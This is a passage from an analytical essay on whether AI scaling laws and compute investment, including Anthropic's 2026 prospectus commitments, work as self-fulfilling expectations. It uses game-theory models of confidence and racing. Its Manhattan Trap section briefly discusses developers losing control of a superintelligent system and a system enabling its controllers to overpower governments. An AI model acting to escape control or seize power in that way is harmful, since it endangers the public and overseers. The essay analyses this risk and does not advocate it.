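The first recipe influenced what developers built, but it was not a self-fulfilling prophecy. In Merton's parable, a bank fails because its depositors believe it will. Developers who believed that size mattered more than data built oversized models, but their belief did not make those models the best use of their compute.

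For a while, though, the results seemed to support them. GPT-3 and its successors used much more compute than earlier models and performed better, as they would have under almost any sensible training recipe. To discover that a smaller model would have done better, developers still had to spend a very large budget on training one. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that developers can usually afford to train a model of this size only once, so they were unlikely to find the mistake by accident.

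Developers followed the recipe until an experiment showed that another one worked better, and then changed what they built. For about two years, their belief in the first recipe shaped how they spent money, but it had no effect on how well a given model learned. Expectations also differed from the technical facts in the case of the larger memory chips that Intel planned but never sold.

The evidence that the first scaling law influenced developers comes from researchers' papers, not company records. Internal plans that cited the law would be better evidence. Developers may also have copied GPT-3's count of 300 billion training tokens because GPT-3 was successful, or may have wanted to announce the world's largest model.

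### Why the law contains no date

Like a learning curve, the formula does not include calendar time, so a forecast also needs an assumption about how quickly compute will grow.

If a developer always divides compute between size and data in the best way, the reducible error is proportional to *C*^(−κ), where:

κ = (α × β) ÷ (α + β)

The values that Hoffmann and colleagues published give an exponent of about 0.15 (0.154 before rounding). If compute grows by a factor *g* each year and nobody improves the algorithms, the reducible error at the end of the year is *g*^(−κ) times what it was at the start:

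Fivefold growth: 5^(−0.154) = 0.78, a cut of 22 per cent a year

1.5-fold growth: 1.5^(−0.154) = 0.94, a cut of 6 per cent a year

The reducible error halves in just under three years at the faster rate and in about eleven years at the slower one. The same scaling law holds in both cases. With the corrected exponent of 0.178, the reducible error falls by 25 per cent a year at the faster rate and 7 per cent at the slower one.

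These percentages apply only to the reducible part of the error. For a model like Chinchilla, with a total loss of about 1.97, a year of fivefold growth would lower that loss by only about 2 per cent. Kaplan and colleagues found a much smaller compute exponent, 0.05, but their formula has no floor *E* and describes the whole loss, so the two exponents are not directly comparable.

### Why the error follows a power law

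Researchers do not agree on where the power law comes from. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) describes its origin as still unclear for the kind of loss language models use.

The most common explanation is that a model's error follows a power law because the frequencies of patterns in its training data do. Text contains many patterns, facts and skills, a few very common and most rare. If the *k*-th most common pattern appears with a frequency proportional to *k*^(−1.34), and a model learns the *K* most common ones, then the patterns it has not learned account for a share of the text that falls roughly as *K*^(−0.34). Each further gain takes longer because the remaining patterns are rarer. This resembles the explanation of learning curves in factories.

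Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue instead that the exponents come from how the models work and hardly depend on the data. They propose three mechanisms:

- Language models convert their outputs into probabilities with a function called softmax. As predictions become more confident, this function slows learning down, so the error falls with the cube root of training time.
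- A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, and the concepts interfere with one another. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the model's width.
- Successive layers make similar corrections whose errors partly average out, so another part of the error is inversely proportional to the number of layers.

The number of parameters is proportional to the width squared times the number of layers. For a well-proportioned model, the two size-related errors therefore fall together as *N*^(−1/3). Since data grows roughly in step with training time, the third error, from training time, falls as *D*^(−1/3). Setting both α and β to one-third in the formula for κ gives one-sixth, or 0.167, which lies between the original and corrected Chinchilla values. The corrected exponents of 0.348 and 0.366 are also close to one-third. Liu and Gore present this as a hypothesis that needs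 more testing, and their evidence is stronger for the effect of training time than for width and depth.

If the data determines the exponents, better-chosen text might make the curve steeper. But if Liu and Gore are right, developers using current designs can improve only the coefficients, which lowers the reducible error without changing how fast it falls as compute grows.

Neither explanation requires anyone to believe in scaling. A researcher who expected larger models to be no better would measure the same loss with the same data and settings. This is a good reason to regard the laws as regularities of learning, and it limits how far MacKenzie's theory applies to them. The theory could still explain why developers keep paying for larger training runs.

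### How uncertain the curve becomes at larger scales

Small choices in fitting a scaling curve can greatly change its predictions for compute budgets far beyond the experiments. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) examined four published sets of training runs. For each set, they looked for curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit, and extended them to 300 times the largest compute budget in the data. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss then differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

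Those are the most extreme curves they found, so a typical pair would disagree less. But at fivefold growth a year, compute increases 300-fold in about three and a half years, which is soon enough to matter for planning. When curves this different fit the data, a company's forecast depends partly on its fitting software and its planners' optimism.

Scaling laws also depend on how parameters are counted. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* reports that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.75 if the count excludes the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and to the power 0.56 if it includes them. Someone who missed this difference could recommend very different model sizes from the same training runs.

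Other errors are much less serious. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines a method used by DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and other companies. The method fits a parabola to the losses at each compute budget and takes the lowest point as the best model size. The true curve is not a parabola, so the estimate can be wrong even when the data contain no noise. For the published experiments behind Meta's Llama 3, the method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent. Czech and colleagues estimate that this would waste 6.5 per cent of the training budget, or about $1.4 million. This error affects a model's design but is too small to threaten the trend.

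### Lower error and better models

Even a perfect scaling law would show only how to get the lowest loss from a given training budget. A company with millions of users also has to pay to run the model, so it may train a smaller one on far more data than the DeepMind recipe recommends. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this deliberate overtraining. According to Czech and colleagues, it is the usual goal for small and medium-sized commercial models, while developers still often train their largest ones close to the recipe. The cost of serving customers has therefore changed what companies build, just as the price of copper influenced Edison's choice of filament.

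Developers also use compute in ways the formula leaves out. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that earns a reward. A finished model can also use more compute on each answer, for example by working through a problem at greater length. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* cites signs of similar regularities in both cases but says researchers have not agreed on a formula for either. A model can therefore improve without moving along the original curve, so the curve is a less complete guide to progress than it was in 2022.

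A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more useful model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that researchers would need to check whether a lower loss led to better performance on real tasks. They also thought that a smooth curve might hide abrupt changes in what models could do.

In *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, Diaz and Madaio (2024) ask who decides what counts as better. For software that suggests words as people type, a company might measure how many suggestions users accept, how long they take to write a text or how many corrections they make afterwards. These measures stand in for whether the software helped, which someone writing to a friend may judge differently from someone writing a scientific paper. As a system reaches more people, it is likely to reach more groups whose values conflict with one another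 or with the chosen measure. The average score can then improve while the system gets worse for some groups.

The title of their paper is overstated, because this argument doesn't disprove the measured relation between data and loss, though it is a reason not to treat loss as a neutral measure of quality. Mollick found that people helped keep the Moore's law trend line straight by changing which chips they counted, and AI developers can similarly choose which test results to plot against compute.

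### What it takes to keep moving along the curve

Each further gain takes more compute than the last. At an exponent of 0.154, halving the reducible error takes about 90 times as much compute, and halving it twice takes roughly 8,000 times as much. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* argues that developers can continue scaling only if they keep getting more computation from the same time and electricity, through better chips, less precise arithmetic, improved software and other changes.

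Its model assumes that a developer uses the same physical resources every year and that efficiency doubles β times a year (a different β from the one in the loss formula). Total compute after *t* years, relative to the starting amount, is:

1 + (2^(β*t*) − 1) ÷ (β × ln 2)

If efficiency doubles every two years, the total after ten years is about 90 times the starting amount, which halves the reducible error at an exponent of 0.154. Without efficiency gains, the total is 11 times the starting amount and the reducible error falls by 31 per cent. The paper itself uses a less favourable exponent of 0.063, which gives reductions of 25 per cent with the efficiency gains and 14 per cent without them.

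The model adds up ten years of computation as if all of it could go into a single training run. If only the current year's compute counts, a developer with constant resources and no efficiency gains makes no progress, which strengthens the paper's argument. But the word "requires" in its title is too strong, because a developer can also make progress by buying more chips and electricity, as long as investors will pay.

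Unlike chip makers under Moore's law, AI developers have no agreed rate for these gains. The paper cites an estimate that the computation needed for a fixed image-recognition result halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. It also cites a 280-fold fall in the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5 between late 2022 and late 2024, or a halving about every three months. These figures measure different things, so a chip supplier or a power company could not plan around them as chip makers' suppliers planned around a target line width for a given year.

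## What the conduct of the AI industry shows

AI companies have to order computing capacity long before they know what it will earn, so each order depends on a forecast. Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that Hyperion, a data centre Meta is building in Louisiana, has a lead time of four to five years. It matters for MacKenzie's theory whether companies are forecasting how good the models will be, how much customers will buy or what rivals will do.

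### What executives say about scale

MacKenzie quotes Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, recalling that the company's founders had a "religious" level of belief that neural networks would keep getting better with scale. They believed this before most of the evidence existed. OpenAI built a series of larger and larger language models, which Kaplan and colleagues then used to measure the scaling law. The founders' belief was therefore part of the reason anyone built models large enough to measure.

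In February 2025 Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By that formula, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. A tenfold increase takes about 1.4 years if resources grow fivefold each year, and 3.3 years if they double each year. Altman added that developers could apparently spend "arbitrary amounts of money" and get predictable gains. He had a reason to make the gains sound certain. A month earlier, according to kube-dojo's *The Infinite Datacenter*, OpenAI and the Japanese investor SoftBank had announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres in four years.

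Spending has grown. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites a projection that Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, nearly double the earlier level, with about three-quarters of it going to AI. But companies could have almost any motive for spending that much. Contracts and internal plans are better evidence, because they show what a company agreed to pay and sometimes how it arrived at the amount.

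### How Anthropic decided how much to buy

The most detailed account of one developer's purchases became public on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to sell shares on the stock market. A prospectus is meant to attract buyers, but it is better evidence than a blog post because a company can be sued for misleading investors.

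In an amended IPO filing of November 2026, Anthropic reported $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing. About half is due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Other published totals start at $518 billion, but they count different things, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. The table lists some of the largest contracts, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

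| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Period | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google chips, on lease | About $161 billion | Five-year leases, some from 2026 | No, except on default |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google | Google chips | At least $114.5 billion | 2026 to 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
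| Amazon | Cloud computing, including Amazon's own chips | At least $110 billion | 2026 to 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Nscale | Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| AMD | MI450 chips | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

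Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at a conference in December 2025 that if the company bought too little capacity, customers would go to competitors, and if it bought too much, it might not earn enough to pay for it. He said Anthropic therefore planned for growth near the 10th percentile of what it thought possible, a level it expected to exceed about nine times out of ten.

In May 2026 the French technology site Clubic reported in *'It surprised us'* that Anthropic had planned capacity for tenfold growth a year, but its revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80-fold in the first quarter. This means they roughly tripled in three months, while the plan implied a 78 per cent rise.

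The ETA10's designer also started from an expected growth rate and worked back to what he needed, but his rate was for computer speed, while Anthropic's was a deliberately cautious forecast of demand. Anthropic's forecast also seems to have limited the growth it underestimated. The company says customers have consistently wanted more computing than it had, so some of the demand in early 2026 must have gone unmet. The expected rate similarly restrained supercomputer designers.

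### Whether the returns explain the spending

An alternative explanation is that AI companies buy computing capacity because it pays. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. A company with that return and unmet demand can order more compute without believing in any law of progress. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) argues similarly that the industry-wide boom is not a pure bubble, because several leading companies have real revenues and the equipment shortages are genuine. It also finds that spending is enormous compared with revenue in some parts of the industry.

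The timing of the purchases weakens this explanation. Anthropic links its improved returns to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so it must have ordered much of the compute it used in the second quarter of 2026 between late 2024 and mid-2025. At the start of 2025 it was earning 40 cents per dollar of compute, so the returns that now seem to justify those orders did not yet exist. Anthropic may have extrapolated its sales, as growing companies often do, but that would still be an expectation about customers rather than scaling laws.

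Belief in continued progress should matter most for spending on research computing, which pays off only if it leads to better or cheaper models. Current demand can justify the computers that answer customers' questions. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026. At least $5.9 billion, about two-thirds, went on training, research and internal use, roughly five times as much as a year earlier. But Anthropic had about $10.7 billion of revenue left after paying for customer service, partner fees and marketing, so it could have been reinvesting a share of its income, as chip makers may have done under Moore's law.

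The long contracts are harder to explain by returns already observed. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five with the largest stated amounts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity, more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic still has to pay for its capacity. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments and that it expects its growth rate to decline.

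The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the end of June 2026 and still had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments. The money came from investors who expected the company to grow, and it helps pay for the capacity that growth requires.

Rivalry is another motive. MacKenzie suggests that developers keep paying for diminishing returns partly because they think the winner will take most of the market, which makes even a slightly better model valuable. A developer with this view has reason to keep spending even if it doubts the scaling laws, as long as it thinks that its competitors trust them and might be right.

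MacKenzie also describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek tested investors' confidence in early 2025 by releasing a successful model that had taken far fewer resources to develop. This briefly threatened to end the boom, but the large technology companies increased their spending. If they had been investing mainly because they thought a good model required enormous amounts of compute, DeepSeek should have made them more cautious. Their behaviour makes more sense if they expected cheaper models to attract more users, or feared falling behind.

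### Measurements that became forecasts

Researchers outside the companies measure AI progress in several ways. They estimate that training compute, an input, grows four- to fivefold a year, but companies rarely publish the figures needed to check this. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index measures results by combining scores from many tests into one scale, so that researchers can compare models evaluated on different tests. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

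| Model | Date | Capabilities index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | – | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | – |

Epoch AI estimates in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Points have no meaning outside the index, so it is hard to say how much more useful a 15-point gain makes a model.

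A time horizon is easier to understand but less certain. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR calculated that horizons had doubled every 89 days since 2024, but about every 196 days since 2019. Two months later it corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Forecasts depend heavily on the period chosen. Going from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, would take roughly 10 months at the faster rate and 21 months at the slower one.

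Anthropic extrapolated the trend in *When AI builds itself* (2026), writing that if it continued, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. Measurements of past models have become a standard for judging future ones, much as Moore's few data points did. This does not show that anyone has changed a budget because of them. Better evidence would be a spending plan that cites the time horizon and changes when METR revises it. METR's correction was too small to be a good test. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20 per cent cut sets the trend back by only about a month, so even a manager who relied on the trend completely might not have changed the plan.

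OpenAI has gone further and set itself a date, aiming to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that, under human direction, can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such dates can organise work inside a company, as the 1993 deadline for 0.35-micrometre lines did at SEMATECH. But anyone with the right instrument could measure the width of a line, whereas OpenAI defined the intern, chose the measurements and decided that it had met the goal. The 2028 date alone also doesn't show whether the company took it from a trend or picked it to motivate staff and investors.

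According to Mowshowitz, the core of the business plan in Anthropic's prospectus is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. In van Lente's terms, a promise about what the technology could do has become a requirement the company has to meet. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC of AI's economic impact, a cumulative $22.5 trillion through 2031, and calls it probably too low. Investors who believe this have a reason to supply the money that would help make it true.

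### From larger training runs to reinforcement learning

Until 2025, developers usually improved language models by training larger ones on more text, a process called pretraining. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, was a very large model built this way. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI has not published either figure. OpenAI relied more on reinforcement learning for GPT-5. Bengio and colleagues report that a growing share of improvement across the industry comes from techniques applied after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, but that more pretraining compute still helps.

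The capabilities index kept rising, gaining 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year. One interpretation is that the trend does not depend on any particular input. When one method became too expensive for what it delivered, developers switched to another, just as supercomputer designers turned to parallelism when faster chips were not enough.

The industry may also have changed what it meant by scaling. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote about model size, data and training compute. Altman's 2025 formula covers the resources used to train and run a model, which is broad enough to include nearly anything a developer buys. If developers can replace each disappointing input with a new one, nobody can ever show that scaling has stopped working. Moore's law lasted through its own changes of definition in a similar way.

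The comparison with Moore's law is only partly fair. With chips, people changed the result they were measuring, whereas in AI the inputs changed and an outside organisation kept calculating the index. But the index has its own bias, because reinforcement learning works best on tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, which are also convenient to put in tests. Part of the rise may therefore come from developers getting better at training models for the kinds of problems found in tests.

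The idea that progress is independent of inputs is also overstated. GPT-5 may have needed less training compute than its predecessor, but that figure covers only one model and leaves out failed experiments and the computing needed to serve users. Anthropic's spending on research computing rose about fivefold in a year. Developers seem to have moved resources between methods while increasing the total. This is evidence against the idea that a prophecy about pretraining locked the industry into ever larger pretraining runs. The broader expectation that each new model must be clearly better than the last persisted, but competition alone could have sustained it.

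### Coordination without a public roadmap

AI developers have no equivalent of the chip industry's public roadmap, and they arrange most of their future capacity in private contracts. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet started. Other companies own the buildings and chips, and can raise the money for them because Anthropic has promised to pay rent.

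These promises also appear in other companies' accounts. capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, lists a twenty-year lease for about 401 megawatts of capacity in Kentucky, which the data-centre company TeraWulf will deliver in 2027 and 2028. Another firm, set up to buy Google chips and lease them to Anthropic, has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. A lender who doubts that Anthropic will still be paying rent in ten years has reason to refuse the loan, just as a chip maker that doubted a supplier's delivery date had reason to postpone its factory. Without the loan, Anthropic doesn't get the capacity it needs to earn the rent. The arrangement depends on lenders' confidence, much as Merton's bank depended on its depositors'.

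Suppliers also learn what developers need by dealing with them in several roles. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell computing to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. These companies can therefore plan for Anthropic's needs without a public timetable. Anthropic warns investors that they could put their own needs first or use what they learn against it. To depend less on them, Anthropic is arranging its own data centres, which partners will build and manage.

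The same contracts also tie AI developers to chip suppliers' release schedules. Anthropic has agreed to take AMD chips whose first capacity is due only in 2027, so both companies are now planning around that date. This is the closest AI equivalent to an entry on the chip roadmap, but a computing contract specifies capacity and price rather than a technical result. A developer could receive every chip on time and still fail to produce a better model, so the contracts stabilise the supply of computing power much more than they stabilise progress.

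They are also more binding than the roadmap was, because Anthropic owes Google and Amazon minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Most of the computers would still arrive even if its managers stopped believing in scaling. The SpaceXAI contract is a large exception, since from early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

### Research on expectations in AI investment

Most recent academic work on these expectations is theoretical. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes a loop in which the hope of higher productivity attracts finance, which pays for infrastructure that makes AI more capable, and more capable AI is supposed to raise productivity. It suggests that firms may automate more of their work to justify past investment. That would be a clear case of a forecast changing behaviour, but the paper does not test the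 idea on particular firms.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that optimistic forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, attract money and talent and so may speed up development. Its main example is Moore's law, so its argument relies on evidence from another industry, and that evidence is disputed. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) says that scaling laws give managers a rationale for continued investment. This is plausible, but managers may use the rationale to justify a decision they have already made.

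*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) argues that AGI attracts investment partly because it is so vague. Nobody can check the promise yet, and people with contradictory hopes can all support it. In nanotechnology, vague promises left firms waiting for one another to invest. AI companies did not wait, perhaps because they already had products that sold and feared that a rival would take the whole market. Vagueness may help companies raise money, but to spend it they still have to order a specific number of chips by a specific date.

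Economists have mostly asked whether the investment will pay off. Storm (2025), in *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*, argues that the data-centre boom is a bubble that will do serious social and financial damage when it bursts. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) uses a mathematical model of how innovations spread through networks and finds that fast adoption combined with heavy investment can produce erratic booms and busts. The model does not cover why real companies invest. Even a crash would not show why they did, because investors could have overestimated demand without having any view on scaling laws.

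None of this work matches Miller and O'Leary's study of Intel, which followed investment decisions inside the company. In a comparable study of an AI developer, researchers would look for an order that managers enlarged, cut or postponed because a scaling forecast had changed, even though sales had not. Anthropic's prospectus gives the amounts and many of the dates. The best public evidence of the forecasts behind those decisions is still Amodei's remarks about the 10th percentile and tenfold growth, which are both about customers.

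## Models of why a trend people sustain can escape their control

If one AI developer stopped buying computing capacity, the industry would barely slow down, even though its growth consists entirely of such purchases. Simple models can explain how a trend that depends entirely on human action can still be one that no single firm can control. They also help identify when a change in beliefs would be enough to stop the trend. The numbers in these models are invented, so they illustrate how a mechanism works but not how strong it is in any real industry.

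### How a loss of confidence heals or spreads

A response curve gives the rate of improvement an industry achieves for each rate it expects. Suppose a product would improve by 20 per cent a year even if nobody expected progress, because some improvements quickly pay for themselves. Each percentage point of expected improvement leads firms to invest enough to add another half a point:

achieved rate = 20 + 0.5 × expected rate

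If firms expect each year what they achieved the year before, the rate settles at 40 per cent, because 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40. Half of the improvement now depends on belief, but the trend can still recover from a setback. If a failed product cuts the expected rate to 20 per cent, firms still achieve 30. They then expect 30 and achieve 35, and within a few years they are almost back at 40.

A curve can have two resting points if some essential investment happens only when confidence is high. Suppose equipment suppliers develop their next machines only if the industry expects to improve by at least 25 per cent a year, and the lack of those machines costs 15 points of improvement:

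expected rate of 25 or more: achieved rate = 20 + 0.5 × expected rate

expected rate below 25: achieved rate = 5 + 0.5 × expected rate

The rate can now settle at either 40 or 10 per cent. The table shows an industry that starts at 40 per cent and suddenly loses confidence.

| Achieved rate (per cent) | One resting point, expected rate falls to 20 | Two resting points, expected rate falls to 30 | Two resting points, expected rate falls to 20 |
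|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 30 | 35 | 15 |
| Year 2 | 35 | 37.5 | 12.5 |
| Year 3 | 37.5 | 38.8 | 11.3 |
| Eventually | 40 | 40 | 10 |

In the last column, the industry ends up at a quarter of its old rate, although its engineers and the physics are the same. To recover, it would again have to expect at least 25 per cent, and it has no reason to expect that from its recent results. Merton's bank was in a similar position once enough depositors had joined the queue.

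One firm also has little power over the trend in this model. Suppose the industry has ten equal firms, and suppliers respond to the average of their expectations. If one firm stops expecting any progress, the average falls from 40 to 36 and the trend recovers. If three do, the average is 28 and the trend still recovers, provided the doubters believe the results they see. If four do, the average is 24 and the industry slides towards the slower rate.

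An outsider would struggle to tell which curve an industry was on, because the two are identical above 25 per cent. Decades of steady growth and several brief scares would look the same on both. The boom in AI spending survived the DeepSeek scare, perhaps because it had only one resting point or because it had another but the shock was too small to move it there.

Technical trouble can also change the curve itself. If the easy improvements run out and the 20 in the first formula falls to 10, the resting point falls from 40 to 20. Belief doubles the loss, because each disappointing year lowers what firms expect of the next. Confidence and progress would decline together, so an observer could easily blame the loss of confidence for a slowdown that began with technical trouble.

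### Two games between rivals

A response curve doesn't show whether anyone would prefer a slower trend. Suppose two rival firms would both be better off if they both slowed down, perhaps because the race is expensive or dangerous. Each can slow down or continue. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 4. If both continue, each gets 2, and a firm that slows down alone gets 0. The outcome depends on the payoff for continuing alone.

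| A firm's choice | Its rival restrains | Its rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 4 | 0 |
| Continue, if continuing alone pays 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Continue, if continuing alone pays 5 | 5 | 2 |

If continuing alone pays 3, a firm that trusts its rival to restrain does best by restraining too. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both firms may still continue, each because it expects the other to. If *p* is the probability that the rival will restrain, restraint is the better choice when:

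4*p* > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 2/3

A firm that is 60 per cent sure its rival will restrain itself therefore continues, while one that is 70 per cent sure restrains itself too. This is a self-fulfilling prophecy, and a change in what each firm expects of the other is enough to break it.

If continuing alone pays 5, the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, so even complete trust makes no difference. The firms need enforcement. A penalty of 2 for breaking an agreement would reduce the reward for continuing alone from 5 to 3, turning the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

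Trust is harder to achieve among many rivals. Suppose a firm has five rivals that decide independently, and the agreement fails if any of them continues. In the trust dilemma, the firm would need to be about 92 per cent sure that each rival will stop, because the chance that all five stop is then 0.92 to the fifth power, or roughly two-thirds. Companies that paused AI work in 2026 faced several competitors.

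An observer cannot tell which game firms are in by watching them race, because either game can end with everyone still racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to chess champions who play hard at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They really are playing chess, but it is a bad strategy. Grace points out that people use the supposed race to justify imposing risks on others and giving up on coordination, and that both justifications work only if racing is in the racers' interest.

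### Whether a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) applies the two games to superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. Advocates of a race say the United States must build superintelligence first because it would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that it would give this advantage, but argue that this makes the race self-defeating.

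Winning the race is worth much less than it seems. If the winner would gain a decisive advantage, a rival has reason to attack the data centres before the project is finished. A system able to defeat a superpower would also threaten its developers' own country if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own government.

In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone is worth 2, a race between both is worth 1 and restraining alone is worth 0. By the same calculation as before, a country should restrain itself if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Inspections could therefore be far from perfect and still give each country enough confidence to restrain itself.

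The result depends on those numbers, and a government chooses according to the value its leaders put on winning. Leaders who were confident that they could control the system and deter an attack might value winning at 12. They would then be in a prisoner's dilemma, even if their confidence was mistaken. Evidence about the dangers could therefore affect their choice as much as evidence about the rival.

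A trust dilemma can also end badly even when both sides fear the technology. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a system they build and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, they build the system. But if inspections reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent, they would not build it.

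It is uncertain whether inspectors could do this. Governments dislike inspections that expose other military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman think a treaty on AI in general would fail because AI's military and civilian uses are so hard to tell apart. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, since building it would probably require enormous data centres that other countries could see. They acknowledge that this would change if developers could spread the training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

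An article in Lawfare argues that military AI has no finish line and that knowledge about AI leaks to competitors, who copy it quickly, which is another reason to doubt the value of winning. Leaks reduce the reward for continuing alone. They also reduce the penalty for holding back alone, because a country that does so can copy some of what it missed. But they make an agreement harder to enforce, since more countries could break it.

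### Resignation, momentum and divided responsibility

The two games assume that everyone makes a deliberate choice. MacKenzie's work on missile accuracy suggests that some people never make one, because they oppose a trend but think resistance is futile. They face their own trust dilemma. Suppose ten senators could stop a weapon by voting together, but each will take the political risk only if she expects the other nine to join her. If each expects only five others to join, nobody acts. The programme goes ahead, and all ten conclude that it was unstoppable.

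Resignation helps sustain a trend only if people would otherwise have acted against it. People who don't care about missiles may also call them inevitable, because that sounds better than admitting indifference. The best evidence that resignation matters would be opponents who stayed quiet while they thought their cause was hopeless and acted once they saw a chance. Resignation over missile accuracy was not universal, since some senators fought the programmes for years.

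The historian Thomas Hughes used "momentum" to describe how large technological systems become harder to redirect as they grow. A new system is relatively easy to shape, but it later acquires factories, trained staff, suppliers and officials whose careers depend on it. I. G. Farben, for example, had chemists who had mastered high-pressure reactions, and it needed another use for their skills and equipment. MacKenzie insisted that momentum belongs to people and organisations as well as machines.

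Vested interests are one part of momentum, and money already spent is another. Suppose a firm starts building a factory that costs 10, expecting it to earn 12. After spending 8, it learns that the factory will earn only 6. Finishing is still rational, because spending the remaining 2 brings in 6, even though the firm would not have started had it known. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon work in much the same way.

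Such commitments delay the effect of a loss of confidence. Factories that firms ordered while confidence was high will still open after it falls, which keeps the achieved rate up for a while. Confidence may recover in the meantime, but the delay may also lead investors to think a trend is healthy after firms have stopped funding the work needed to continue it.

The political theorist Langdon Winner emphasised divided responsibility in the 1970s. A large technical system involves so many people that each can do a small job without deciding where the whole system is going. An engineer meets a specification, a manager approves a budget, and a politician votes for a programme that experts recommend. Critics who complain to any of them are told that someone else made the real decision. The trend can continue even if no one mistrusts a rival or thinks resistance is futile, so trust and penalties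 would do little to help. Someone would need the knowledge and authority to make decisions about the system as a whole.

### Selection by competition

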